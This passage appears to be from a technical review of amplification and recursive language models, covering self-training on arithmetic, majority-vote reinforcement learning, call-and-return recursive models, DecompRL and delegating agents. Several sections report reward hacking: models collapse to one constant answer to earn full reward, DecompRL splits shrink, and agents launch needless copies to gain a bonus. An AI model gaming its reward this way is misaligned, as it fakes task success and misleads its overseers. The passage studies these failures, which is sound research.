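In another test, the network stayed accurate even when random numbers replaced 80% of the answers to 19-digit sums. With the same share of correct answers, its own mistakes did more harm than random ones. As in the earlier tests of overseer failures, random errors gave the network no pattern to learn, but most of its own wrong digits were off by one, and missing digits were concentrated near the end of the answer. The next network can learn such patterns and repeat them.

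The networks also memorized individual mistakes. Over further rounds of training, accuracy fell on the 19-digit problems that they had originally answered wrongly. Memorizing mistakes did not always cause an avalanche, because a network could memorize some wrong answers as exceptions and still apply the correct rule to new problems.

Requiring networks to agree removes mistakes that differ between them, such as those that depend on random starting weights, but not mistakes they share, which can come from gaps in their training data. In randomly chosen sums, for example, a carry rarely passes through many columns in a row. Lee and colleagues tested such cases on networks trained on sums of up to 19 digits. Reverse addition remained nearly perfect, but accuracy in the normal order fell to 80% when a carry passed through 20 columns. If several networks missed the same carry, they could agree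 on a wrong answer of the right length, and it would pass both filters.

### When agreement becomes the goal

Later researchers applied voting to much larger language models, often with a single model supplying all the votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics question 32 times. They used reinforcement learning to reward every answer that matched the most common one. On two sets of training problems, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

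On a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, then peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned the full reward because the answers always agreed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping before the collapse by checking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers, which again requires ground-truth labels.

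*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from two science questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model reached the correct results in its written reasoning (68.4 grams of sugar for the first) but gave 0 as its final answer to both. It received full reward because all its attempts gave that same answer.

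The training method made this failure more likely than it was in the arithmetic experiments. Lee and colleagues used agreement between separately trained networks to select training examples, but never rewarded the networks for agreeing. With a single model, training increases the same agreement that is used to judge its answers.

Collecting more votes does not solve this problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), taking more samples per question made the majority answers steadier. But when a small model trained on competition problems where its majority answer was nearly always wrong, its answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, which is a particular problem for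 bootstrapping because it depends on moving to harder questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when such training works as an unsettled question.

### What outside help each method had

The 2018, 2023 and 2025 experiments all trained networks on targets the networks had helped produce, but they relied on different kinds of outside help.

| | Five tasks, 2018 | Addition, 2023 | Arithmetic, strings and mazes, 2025 |
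|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers supplied | Answers to primitive questions only | Sums of up to six digits, with and without written steps | Millions of solved problems at the easier levels |
| Who split the problem | A hand-written program, imitated by H′ | The model, after learning from a program's examples | Nobody, although the multiplication examples included written steps |
| Outside information in later training targets | The overseer's decisions and correct primitive answers | None | None, except in tests with an outside checker |
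| Why targets could be better than direct answers | Splitting | Splitting, voting and comparing a + b with b + a | Filtering, where used |

Christiano and colleagues supplied fewer correct answers, but the overseer's rule still defined the task at every recursion depth. In the later experiments, the initial examples had to define it. If two rules fit all the examples but differ on longer problems, self-training cannot show which is correct. The network keeps whichever rule it happened to learn, and separately trained networks may all learn the same wrong one.

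In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that this kind of generalization works under suitable conditions. They studied a task close to permutation powering, in which a network tracks an item's position as a series of permutations moves it. A one-layer Transformer can double the length it solves at each stage by training on its own solutions, up to the maximum length in their setting. The network writes down every intermediate position, so the proof does not cover distilling the whole calculation into one step.

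Other successors add outside information by checking answers. In *LADDER* (2025), a language model writes easier versions of a hard problem, then easier versions of those, until it can solve them. The method needs numerical checks of the answers but no human-written solutions. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that keeps only answers an outside checker accepts. A better model produces more accepted answers, and so more data for the next round. The paper's guarantee of steady improvement holds only if the initial model is neither too weak nor too close to the method's limit.

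Shin and colleagues compared training with and without a splitting rule on addition in the normal order. Both methods started from the same networks, which had trained on numbers of three to seven digits and could also add eight-digit numbers accurately. One method joined the sums of blocks of digits, leaving out problems where a carry passed from one block to another. It reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. The other used the network's direct answers with Lee and colleagues' length filter. It learned nine-digit sums in the first round and made no further progress in the next 15. From ten digits on, most of its answers were wrong, and the filter could not detect wrong answers of the right length.

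Lee and colleagues had reached 70 digits with the same filter after starting from correct sums of up to ten digits. How far self-labelling goes therefore depends heavily on how well the initial network generalizes, which is hard to know in advance. A valid splitting rule reduces this dependence because it builds each new answer from problems the network can already solve. In the first round of Shin and colleagues' experiment with text-processing commands, 91% of the labels built from separate commands were correct, compared with 8% of the labels the model wrote directly.

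## Models That Call Themselves on Subproblems, 2026

The 2018 experiments split questions only to produce training targets. After training, the agent X answered in one step. In 2026, several research groups trained models that also split problems when they run, including agents for language tasks in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026). This resembles amplification without distillation, because each copy of the model does the overseer's work and passes subproblems to further copies.

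The change requires more computation. In permutation powering, X gives σ⁶³(x) in one call, while a model that kept splitting would need 31 calls as well as the lookups. But the model never has to compress a long computation into a single step, so it may be able to solve problems larger than any in its training.

### Call, return and a stack of frames

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a recursive model, which is an ordinary language model with two extra operations, call and return. To hand over a subproblem, the model writes it between two markers that signal a call. Software then pauses the model and starts a second copy, with the same weights, on a new text that contains only the subproblem. The second copy can make calls of its own. When it finishes, it writes its answer between two markers that signal a return. The software removes the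 second copy's text, adds the answer to the first copy's text and lets the first copy continue.

Yang and colleagues call each of these texts a frame. The paused frames form a stack, and the network reads only the one on top, the active frame. For example, suppose the model has to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of every result:

| Step | Active frame | What the network does |
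|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | Calls square(double(2)) |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | Calls double(2) |
| 3 | double(2) | Returns 4 |
| 4 | square(double(2)), with 4 filled in for double(2) | Returns 6, the last digit of 16 |
| 5 | add(square(double(2)), 1), with 6 filled in for the square | Returns 7 |

At step 3 the stack is three frames deep. By step 5 the active frame contains the 6 but not the 4 that led to it. A model that reasons by chain of thought writes all its steps into one continuous text, so it would still have the 4 in its context at step 5.

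A frame holds roughly the information that H′, the imitator of the overseer, received in 2018: a question and the answers to its subquestions so far, but not the work that produced those answers. H′ sent its subquestions to X, which answered them directly, whereas a recursive model sends them to another copy of itself, which can split them again.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in principle, a recursive model can carry out much longer computations than a model that writes everything into one text. If both can read only S tokens (words, digits or symbols) at a time, the length of the computations they can carry out grows exponentially with S for the recursive model, but at most roughly as S² for the other. However, the proof may need an exponentially deep stack, and the basic recursive model solves a repeated subproblem again each time it appears, as the 2018 rule for chains of definitions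 did.

### Logic puzzles and small-board Go

One of Yang and colleagues' two experiments used satisfiability, the task that Saunders had added to the 2018 code. A program solved logic puzzles by choosing a variable, trying it as true, simplifying the formula, and trying false if that failed. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to reproduce these searches, with one call for each choice. The training puzzles had at most 30 clauses. On 100 new puzzles of each difficulty, the model answered 98% of the easy ones and 95% of the medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which had 31 to 50 clauses, it scored 64%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model showed some transfer to larger problems but was far from dependable on them.

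Much larger models without this training did worse. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. The comparison can't separate the benefit of recursion from the benefit of training on thousands of correct searches. The frames were not fully isolated, because each also included the original puzzle.

The second experiment, on a 4×4 Go board, was a fairer test because the networks were the same size and trained on the same searches, which an exact solver had produced. The recursive network reproduced the whole search for 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for a chain-of-thought network. When the searches were longer than any in training, the recursive network reproduced 38.5% and the chain-of-thought network 1.0%. The recursive network never read more than 54 tokens at once, while the chain-of-thought network read up to 16,356.

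On positions like those in training, the chain-of-thought network gave the right result 96.9% of the time but supported it with a valid search only 81.6% of the time. Some of its right answers therefore lacked a sound proof, which raised the question of what such a network learns when it can read everything it has written.

### Longer and deeper than the training problems

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that question with the kind of expression traced above. They trained two six-layer Transformers on the same correct executions. One read the full trace, with every call and return in a single text, while the other read one active frame at a time.

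Some of the functions call themselves, so a short expression can lead to a long computation. One of them, accum_sum(n, acc), adds the numbers from n down to 1 to the running total acc. For example, accum_sum(3, 0) calls accum_sum(2, 3), which calls accum_sum(1, 5), which calls accum_sum(0, 6), which returns 6.

When training and test expressions came from the same source, the two networks ended up about equally good. The recursive network needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the full-trace network caught up. The researchers then limited the training traces to 595 tokens and tested both networks on longer ones:

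| Length of test trace, in multiples of 595 tokens | Network reading only the active frame | Network reading the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (within the training range) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

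Most answers are single digits, so 10% is about what guessing would give. The last row appears to cover only 72 expressions, of which the recursive network got 55 right and the full-trace network got 7.

The researchers saw a similar difference after training the networks on stacks of up to ten frames. The full-trace network became steadily less accurate as the stacks got deeper, while the recursive network remained accurate.

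The recursive network must have made very few errors at each step. In an example the researchers print in full, a trace of 100 tokens takes 11 steps, so a trace of 1,000 tokens would take about 110 at the same rate. If any mistake makes the answer wrong, 99.6% accuracy over 110 steps means about one mistake per 27,000 steps. The network had correct examples of every kind of step, and each step was small.

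Both networks used learned position vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode each token's place in the text. The full-trace network had never trained on texts much longer than 595 tokens, so it had no chance to learn useful vectors for later positions, which probably explains part of its collapse. The recursive network restarts its position count with every frame, and the longest training frame had only 115 tokens. Deeper stacks usually produce longer traces too, so the same problem may have affected the depth results.

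The recursive network also had trouble with frames longer than those in training. When the researchers left out expressions with frames of more than 115 tokens, its accuracy in the last row rose from 76.4% to 85.0%. Frame length explains some but not most of the errors on very long traces.

### Copying an answer from the trace

Another set of experiments avoided the problem of length. Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data, a pattern that gave the right answer without the intended computation. The shortcut no longer worked on the test expressions, which were otherwise much like the training ones.

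In one version, every training expression had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z stands for a longer expression. The researchers chose Y so that the final answer always equalled the value of Z. For example, if Z is 7, squaring it twice gives 2,401, which ends in 1, so Y is 6 and the answer is 1 + 6 = 7. The full-trace network could copy this 7 from earlier in the text. When the recursive network reached the final addition, its frame contained the 1 and the 6 but not the 7. It couldn't work backwards from the 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice.

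For the test, the researchers changed Y. If Y is 3, the correct answer is 4, but copying Z still gives 7. The full-trace network copied Z in 92.7% of test cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive network was right in 87.3%.

Another version used yes-or-no questions. In training, the answer corresponded to whether the final token stood at an odd or even position in the full trace. After the researchers reversed this pattern, the full-trace network scored 9.7% and the recursive network 99.7%. Across all six versions, the full-trace network scored between 0.3% and 14.7% on the altered problems, and the recursive network between 86.0% and 99.7%. The full-trace network was almost perfect on the unaltered problems in every version.

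These results show that a full-trace network will readily use a shortcut if there is one, but not how often such shortcuts occur in unmodified data. The researchers also left out versions in which the frame itself gave away the hidden value. Isolation only removes clues outside the frame, so the recursive network could have learned the same shortcut in those versions.

Restricting what the frame contains can also remove necessary information. In some early versions, the frame did not contain enough to determine the correct answer, so the recursive network failed. Someone therefore has to decide what information each subproblem needs, which is easy for arithmetic expressions. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize* that reliable AI agents may need restrictions of this kind to rule out bad explanations.

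### Why a shorter rule can be the wrong one

Yang and colleagues explain these failures with an idealized learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. Real networks do not follow this principle exactly, but they tend to prefer simple rules.

A full-trace network can learn the intended rule. The researchers prove that it can pick out the active frame from the full trace and do what a recursive network would do, using a fixed number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more weights. This helps explain why it catches up on familiar problems. But the full trace also makes other rules possible, such as "copy the number that Z returned", which may be shorter to describe than the real computation.

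Their theorem applies to any rule that reads the full trace, fits the training data, and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the active frame. For any such rule, the training data contain at least one frame that the rule handles correctly within the full trace but gets wrong when the frame appears alone.

The proof is by contradiction. If the rule gave the same answers from the frames alone, it would be a rule that needs only the active frame and fits all the training data. But it is shorter than the shortest such rule, which is impossible, so it must answer differently for at least one frame. The network has learned how the answer appears in the surrounding text rather than how to solve the subproblem.

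A recursive network cannot fail in this way. If it handles a frame correctly in training, it will also do so inside any larger problem, because it receives the same input. Many long computations consist largely of repeated frames. For example, both arguments of accum_sum are single digits, so there are only 100 possible pairs, however long the trace becomes. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes the same principle in related work, where splitting turns an unfamiliar computation into a series of simple, familiar steps.

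The guarantee covers only frames that were in the training data. If a network never had to compute square(8) in training, the theorem does not imply that it will return 4. Many test expressions probably contained new frames, since the generator can nest functions in many ways. The recursive network handled most of them well, but through ordinary generalization between similar inputs, which the theorem does not cover. A model that splits open-ended problems would constantly encounter new subproblems.

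### Discovering a split through reward

In all these experiments, a program had already fixed how to split each problem. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find its own splits for programming problems. They worked mainly at the AI company Meta and used two copies of the model:

1. One copy reads the problem and describes up to six functions that would together solve it. It specifies the inputs and outputs of each function but does not write the code.
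2. The other copy writes eight versions of each function. It reads all the descriptions but none of the code for the other functions.
3. A program combines the versions into complete solutions and runs a random 512 of them on hidden tests. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Writing the functions separately yields many candidate programs from few model runs. With n functions and k versions of each, the model runs nk + 1 times, and the versions can be combined into kⁿ possible programs. Six functions with eight versions each take 49 runs and give 8⁶ = 262,144 programs.

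On a hard problem, nearly all of them fail. An average reward would hardly register a single success, so Decugis and colleagues combined the rewards r₁ to rₘ into a score that gives more weight to successes:

s = β log[(e^(r₁/β) + … + e^(rₘ/β)) / m]

As β increases from zero, s falls from the best reward toward the average. With β = 0.07, which they used for one of their main models, s is about 0.56 if one program in 512 passes, while the average reward is 0.002. The model samples eight splits of each problem, and each split's credit is the score with its programs included minus the score without them.

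The researchers trained the splitting copy first, then the code-writing copy. When they trained both together, the outputs lost their variety. In another test, not training the code-writing copy did not reduce performance, which suggested that splitting was the harder skill to learn.

Splitting problems into subproblems helped only after training. With about 4,000 tokens per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.0% of a set of programming problems by writing whole programs and 11.0% when prompted to split them. After DecompRL training, it solved 18.0%.

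DecompRL's advantage over other training methods depended on how much text the model could generate. With 5,000 tokens per problem, the DecompRL model solved 18% of the problems, while a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, solved 29%. DecompRL led by 44% to 40% with 100,000 tokens and by 48% to 44% with 500,000. Two methods designed to make better use of many attempts reached 46% with the largest budget, about two percentage points behind DecompRL (roughly six of the 279 problems).

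DecompRL needed about 4,000 tokens to produce 512 candidate programs, compared with 198,000 to write all 512 in full. But running each candidate on the tests took far longer than writing it, so total machine time per problem fell only from about 14,000 to 11,900 seconds. The saving was larger when many candidates ran in parallel.

The reward depended only on whether the finished programs passed, so it did not directly encourage the model to split problems sensibly. Decugis and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the smallest number, no less than n, whose binary digits are all 1. For n = 5, the answer is 7. The trained model listed six functions, including an empty placeholder and two with almost the same name and purpose. Some of the programs built from this list were still correct.

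The splits also became smaller during training. If they shrank to a single function, the model would be back to writing whole programs. The researchers regard the shrinkage as a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Simple bonuses for larger splits also led to reward hacking, and they could delay the shrinkage but did not eliminate it.

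Decugis and colleagues propose using DecompRL to find solutions to hard problems, then training an ordinary model to write those solutions directly. This would bring back the distillation step, with the slow system that splits problems into subproblems as the teacher.

### What each kind of learning requires

H′ learned to split by imitating a rule, so the 2018 system needed only a valid rule and correct answers to primitive questions.

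In principle, H′ could have become a recursive model with no further information by calling itself instead of X. It could then have reduced σ⁶³ step by step to single lookups. Recursion would also work for definitions and wildcard patterns, because their rules always lead to simpler questions. It would not work for shortest paths, because one question leads directly back to itself and the calls would never end.

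Yang and colleagues had to train their networks on correct traces, which supplied the right way to split each problem and the right answer to every subproblem. The 2018 agent could get such answers only from lookups. But the recursive networks needed no training on problems above the size limit. This method suits tasks where a program can solve small cases and the large ones work the same way. If the large cases differ, nothing in the training will correct the networks, whereas the 2018 agent kept receiving new targets from the overseer's rule at every depth.

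DecompRL needed tests to check whether a program was correct, though it did not need a splitting rule or a correct program to start from. Each training problem had about ten tests, and someone had to know the correct outputs. The 2018 agent had no comparable check on its final answers.

The tests also make it safe to let the model change how it splits a problem, because they define the goal independently of the splitting. In 2018 the splitting rule defined the task, so letting a model change that rule could have changed the goal.

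*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) combines imitation with reward. One network proposes an intermediate goal, and a second network with fixed weights writes the piece of program that should reach it. The first network learns partly by imitating correct goals and partly from a reward, which is higher when its goal makes the second network more likely to write the correct piece. This method needs a correct program for every training task, already divided into pieces. Imitation proved necessary even with that much information in the reward. In a single run without imitation, the first network settled on useless goals that happened not to hinder the second network during training, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks.

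## What the Results Say About Natural-Language Tasks

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for questions such as which of two transit systems a city should build, but they tested it on permutations and graphs. They argued that the results should carry over to such questions, and they listed ways their experiments were easier than the real problem. Researchers have since built and trained language models that hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. This work provides some more direct evidence about natural-language tasks.

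### The case for transfer

The argument assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the agent X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues compared this to organizing a team of people, and thought the copies would be easier to organize. Even a small advantage gives X something better to imitate. The copies can also work one after another, so the method can handle tasks that simultaneous workers could not share. Because each copy has trained only to answer the question it receives, the overseer does not have to manage office politics or conflicting aims. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite these problems.

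In the example of the two transit designs, the overseer's question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and effects that don't appear in a budget, such as disruption to the city. For construction, copies of X look for comparable projects, estimate what those cost and work out how the new one differs. A final copy then compares the two designs using the answers to all the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expected this copy to outperform one that had to make a snap judgment, even if the overseer had chosen the subquestions inefficiently.

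The team's advantage must still be larger than what X loses in distillation. Suppose the team does 10% better than one copy, and X loses 5% of the team's performance when it learns to imitate the team. X then improves by 4.5% per round, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. If X loses 10% instead, it gets 1% worse per round. The 2018 researchers could tell whether X was improving because they had the correct answers, which a city planner would not have.

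Christiano and colleagues also expected splitting to be easier to learn than solving, because splitting a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without X's help. An overseer who finds X useless can ignore it, so access to X shouldn't make the job harder. But the overseer model H′ has to imitate the overseer, which is a different job. People can split a yes-or-no question in many reasonable ways, even though it has only two possible answers, and two experienced planners would probably split it differently. Predicting a planner's subquestions could therefore take more data than predicting the planner's verdict.

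### What the experiments left out

Christiano and colleagues listed four simplifications: a program split the questions, ordinary algorithms could solve the problems, X learned by imitation rather than from a reward, and the training questions included all the necessary subquestions. Because of the first, the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They left removing these simplifications to future work and said that doing so would be the real test of whether the method is useful.

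OpenAI assumed that a person can split the task and can do very small instances of it. In its example of defending a computer network, the person asks about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The question about interaction has to wait for the other two answers, which is possible because the copies can work in sequence. But this split is less tidy than the ones from 2018. To find σ⁶³(x), the overseer only has to pass one number from the first σ³¹ question to the next. An attack that begins on a router and ends on a server might not appear in either of the first two answers, and the copy asked about interactions would then have no information about it.

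Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treated the same assumption as a condition for the method's success. If people can always break tasks they cannot solve into easier ones, amplification should be able to compete with other ways of building advanced AI. It might fail if some tasks require flashes of insight that no team dividing up the work could reproduce. Only the people who would supply the training data need to be able to break tasks down this way, and they could be specially trained experts.

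### What changes when the questions are in words

Every subanswer in the 2018 experiments had a clear meaning and was either right or wrong, but answers in words are often ambiguous. If a copy of X reports that one transit design "serves commuters better", an overseer who receives only that sentence cannot tell whether it means shorter journeys or more punctual trains. However, an answer in words can also be partly right. A cost estimate that is 5% too high will rarely change the choice between two designs, whereas one wrong subanswer always gives the wrong power of a permutation. Errors may therefore compound more slowly in language tasks, but they are harder to detect, because an overseer cannot check whether a summary is fair with a simple lookup, as the 2018 overseer could for the existence of an edge.

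Primitive questions are also harder to find. A system can look up the exact cost a report gives for a tram line in another city, but a person or a model has to judge whether the figure was reported honestly and whether the two cities are comparable. Both make mistakes. These mistakes could matter a great deal, because accuracy on connected rooms in Shin and colleagues' grid experiment depended heavily on accuracy on single rooms.

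The 2018 researchers could make problems harder by increasing the size of a graph or the power of a permutation. The length of a text is a much less reliable guide to difficulty. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 44.0 out of 100 on a task that involved classifying nearly every entry in a text of 131,000 tokens and combining the results. It scored only 0.1 on a text of 32,000 tokens when the task required it to consider nearly all pairs of entries. The shorter text was harder because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. No such formula exists for questions about transit, and a subquestion may even be harder than the original question. For example, forecasting how many people will ride a train in 30 years may be harder than choosing the better of two designs. This makes it difficult to plan a curriculum or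 to check that the training set contains enough easy questions.

A pretrained language model can attempt more of the subquestions an overseer might ask than the 2018 agent could. It can already attempt questions about interest rates, soil or timetables, but its answers may be poor, and amplification will improve them only if such questions come up in training.

High-quality language models have also made imitating the overseer more realistic. Hubinger suggests letting the model take the person's place for a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident. But the 2018 rules fit on a few lines, while people rely on knowledge they cannot fully explain. A good translator may notice that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing which rule it breaks, but could lose this ability if separate copies of the translator each handled a few words. A person who splits tasks into very small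 pieces may therefore be a less capable overseer than the same person working normally.

Finally, the 2018 tasks involved no value judgments. Adding two sums or comparing two distances has only one correct answer, but a transit planner has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh present costs against future ones. The experiments therefore could not test whether X would learn such judgments. This would be hard to test anyway, because if H′ gave construction noise half as much weight as the overseer would, the result might look like a reasonable difference of opinion rather than an error.

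### When the pieces are harder than the whole

For some tasks, learning all the subtasks is harder than learning the task itself. For example, a network can learn to predict a property of a molecule from measured examples. An overseer who knew quantum mechanics might instead split the question into the steps of a physical simulation, and X would then have to learn to answer questions about the intermediate states, which seems much harder than predicting the one property. If the overseer did not know quantum mechanics, the problem would be harder still, because the copies of X would first have to discover the theory.

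X has to learn to answer the questions at every layer of the tree of subquestions. If it cannot learn to answer the questions about the simulation, the questions that depend on them will never get good training targets, even though an unlimited team of overseers could answer every question in the tree. The size of the tree is not the problem, since producing each training target requires splitting only one question, once.

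A defender of amplification can reply that the overseer doesn't have to simulate anything. The overseer can split a task in any way that leads to good predictions, even by a rule of thumb that works for reasons nobody understands. But people might trust an amplified system because each of its steps makes sense to them. Using such a rule would require a separate argument that it is safe.

A simpler solution is to train another network on the measurements and let the overseer consult it. Its predictions would answer primitive questions, and chemists could measure how often they were wrong. But this requires measurements, and amplification is meant for tasks without them. The molecule example is therefore a weak objection to using amplification where ordinary training is impossible. It is a stronger objection to the general claim that splitting a task makes it easier to learn, because a task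 without labels can have subquestions of this kind that nobody has measured either.

### Splitting long texts

*Recursive Language Models* provides evidence about how well language models can split problems stated in words. Zhang and colleagues store the user's text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model. The model receives only basic information, such as the text's length and a short extract from the beginning. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send questions about the pieces to other language models. Like H′, it can direct work on material it never reads in full. The main experiments involved no training, so they tested amplification without distillation.

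In the tests below, GPT-5 directed the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions. With one level of calls, GPT-5 could call ordinary language models. With two or three levels, the models it called could write code and make their own calls.

| | Questions about computer code | Research in 1,000 documents | Classifying entries | Considering pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
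| Code, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Much of the improvement came from writing code, not from asking subquestions. The 1,000 documents contained 6 to 11 million tokens, more than GPT-5 could read at once, so it scored zero without a way to search them. Adding one level of calls raised scores on the code and research tasks by only three or four points. The gains were larger for classifying entries (20 points) and considering pairs (14 points), where the model had to understand nearly every entry and could not rely on keyword searches. These tests were small, with 50 classification tasks and 20 involving pairs.

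Calls did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66.0 on the questions about computer code without calls, but 56.0, 54.0 and 44.0 with one, two and three levels of calls. It often made programming errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that deeper recursion passed this problem on to the copies. A team of copies can therefore do worse than a single copy if the model isn't good at coordinating them, which contradicts the main assumption behind amplification.

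How GPT-5 first split a problem strongly affected the results. Zhang and colleagues gave it different examples of how to split a problem, then categorized its first attempt on each classification task. The examples greatly improved the first split and the final score, even when they came from unrelated tasks. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one made success more likely.

A 2026 revision of the paper includes a test on long reasoning problems made up of interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them on its own, 50.6% when it could write code and call other models, and 65.6% when it also received hints about how to split the problems. The averages hide large differences between subjects:

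| | GPT-5.2 alone | With code and calls | With hints as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Without hints, GPT-5.2 did much worse in mathematics and computer science than it did alone, but the hints raised its performance above what it achieved alone. They gave it some of the help that the 2018 overseer's rules had provided, and the results suggest that a language model cannot always work out such rules itself.

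One experiment suggests, however, that a model can learn to split tasks from relatively few examples. Zhang and colleagues had a 480-billion-parameter model attempt 750 tasks three times each. They removed attempts that scored zero or ended after a single step, and used about 1,000 of the remaining attempts to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The small model learned to do the job of H′, writing code and asking useful subquestions. Its scores on the four tasks in the first table rose by a median of 28.3%, although the training tasks were unrelated to them. But the filter relied on benchmark scores, which depend on correct answers.

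### Training agents to delegate

The next step was to train a model to make these decisions by trial and error. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, a language model can do a task itself or launch copies of itself to do parts of it, and the copies can launch further copies. Reinforcement learning trains them all as a single model. Each copy receives the reward

R = s + λ × (average of s for the copies it launched)

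where s measures success on its own task, from 0 to 1. The number λ sets the size of a bonus for handing out subtasks that the other copies complete. If λ is 0.4 and a copy succeeds with the help of four others, three of which succeed, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

The researchers compared this with training a single agent that could not delegate:

| Task | Single agent | Agent with copies | Source of reward |
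|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting items in a text game | 73% | 96% | A program checked the main task and every subtask |
| Questions about long game transcripts | 0.203 | 0.320 | Correct answers for the main task; GPT-5-mini judged the subtasks |
| Research questions on the web | 24% | 40% | GPT-5-mini judged the subtasks |

The figures for the transcripts are average scores out of 1. The research test had only 50 questions, of which the agent with copies answered 20 correctly and the single agent answered 12.

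Training on moderately difficult crafting problems also prepared the agent for harder ones. It solved 88% of the hard problems, compared with 20% for the single agent, though both had enough context to solve them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* acknowledges that most of its subtasks resemble smaller versions of the original task, as in the 2018 experiments, whereas real projects often combine different kinds of work, such as finding information, checking it and fixing errors.

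The results on the research questions support the 2018 argument that copies can work one after another. Only 1.6% of the calls to copies ran at the same time as others, because most steps needed an earlier result. Delegation still improved the success rate by 16 percentage points. But on questions that both systems answered correctly, the agent with copies took about 18 times as long.

The training method also partly solves the problem of choosing training questions. Every subtask the model gives to a copy of itself becomes a training task, so the training set changes as the model changes how it splits problems. But each new subtask needs a score, and for the transcripts and research questions, another language model had to provide it.

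One of the experiments shows that rewarding a model for how it delegates can give it a reason to delegate badly. When the bonus depended on the number of copies that succeeded instead of the proportion, the agent launched many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Success on the main task fell sharply after 40 training steps. Christiano and colleagues had avoided such problems by training each copy only to answer its own question.

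### Agents that grade their own subtasks

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the need for an outside judge. Before handing a subtask to a copy of itself, the model writes a rubric, which is a weighted list of success criteria. It cannot change the rubric after the copy starts work. Another call to the same model later scores the result from 0 to 1, and this score becomes the copy's reward.

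A model that writes its own marking scheme could make the scheme too lenient. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues also trained the model to write rubrics that agree with outside checks. Several copies attempted the same subtask, and a program or another language model decided which ones succeeded. For each pair of a successful and a failed attempt, the penalty was

max(0, δ − s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ is the rubric's score for the success, s₂ is its score for the failure, and δ is the smallest acceptable gap. If δ is 0.2 and the rubric gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, there is no penalty.

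A further reward encouraged useful splits. If the whole task succeeded, the reward for each decision to delegate was the share of the lowest-level subtasks that came from it, and if the task failed, the reward was zero. For example, when the task succeeded, a decision that led to four of the ten lowest-level subtasks received 0.4.

Lyu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the crafting game and on text games that require coordination. The baseline was the training method from *Recursive Agent Optimization*, in which a program judged the crafting subtasks and a language model judged the coordination subtasks.

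| | Crafting | Coordination | Calls to the judge for coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.9% | 51.9% | 147,800 |
| Rubrics without training | 72.3% | 51.1% | 0 |
| Trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% | 43,700 |
| Trained rubrics and reward for splits | 74.3% | 65.1% | 35,790 |

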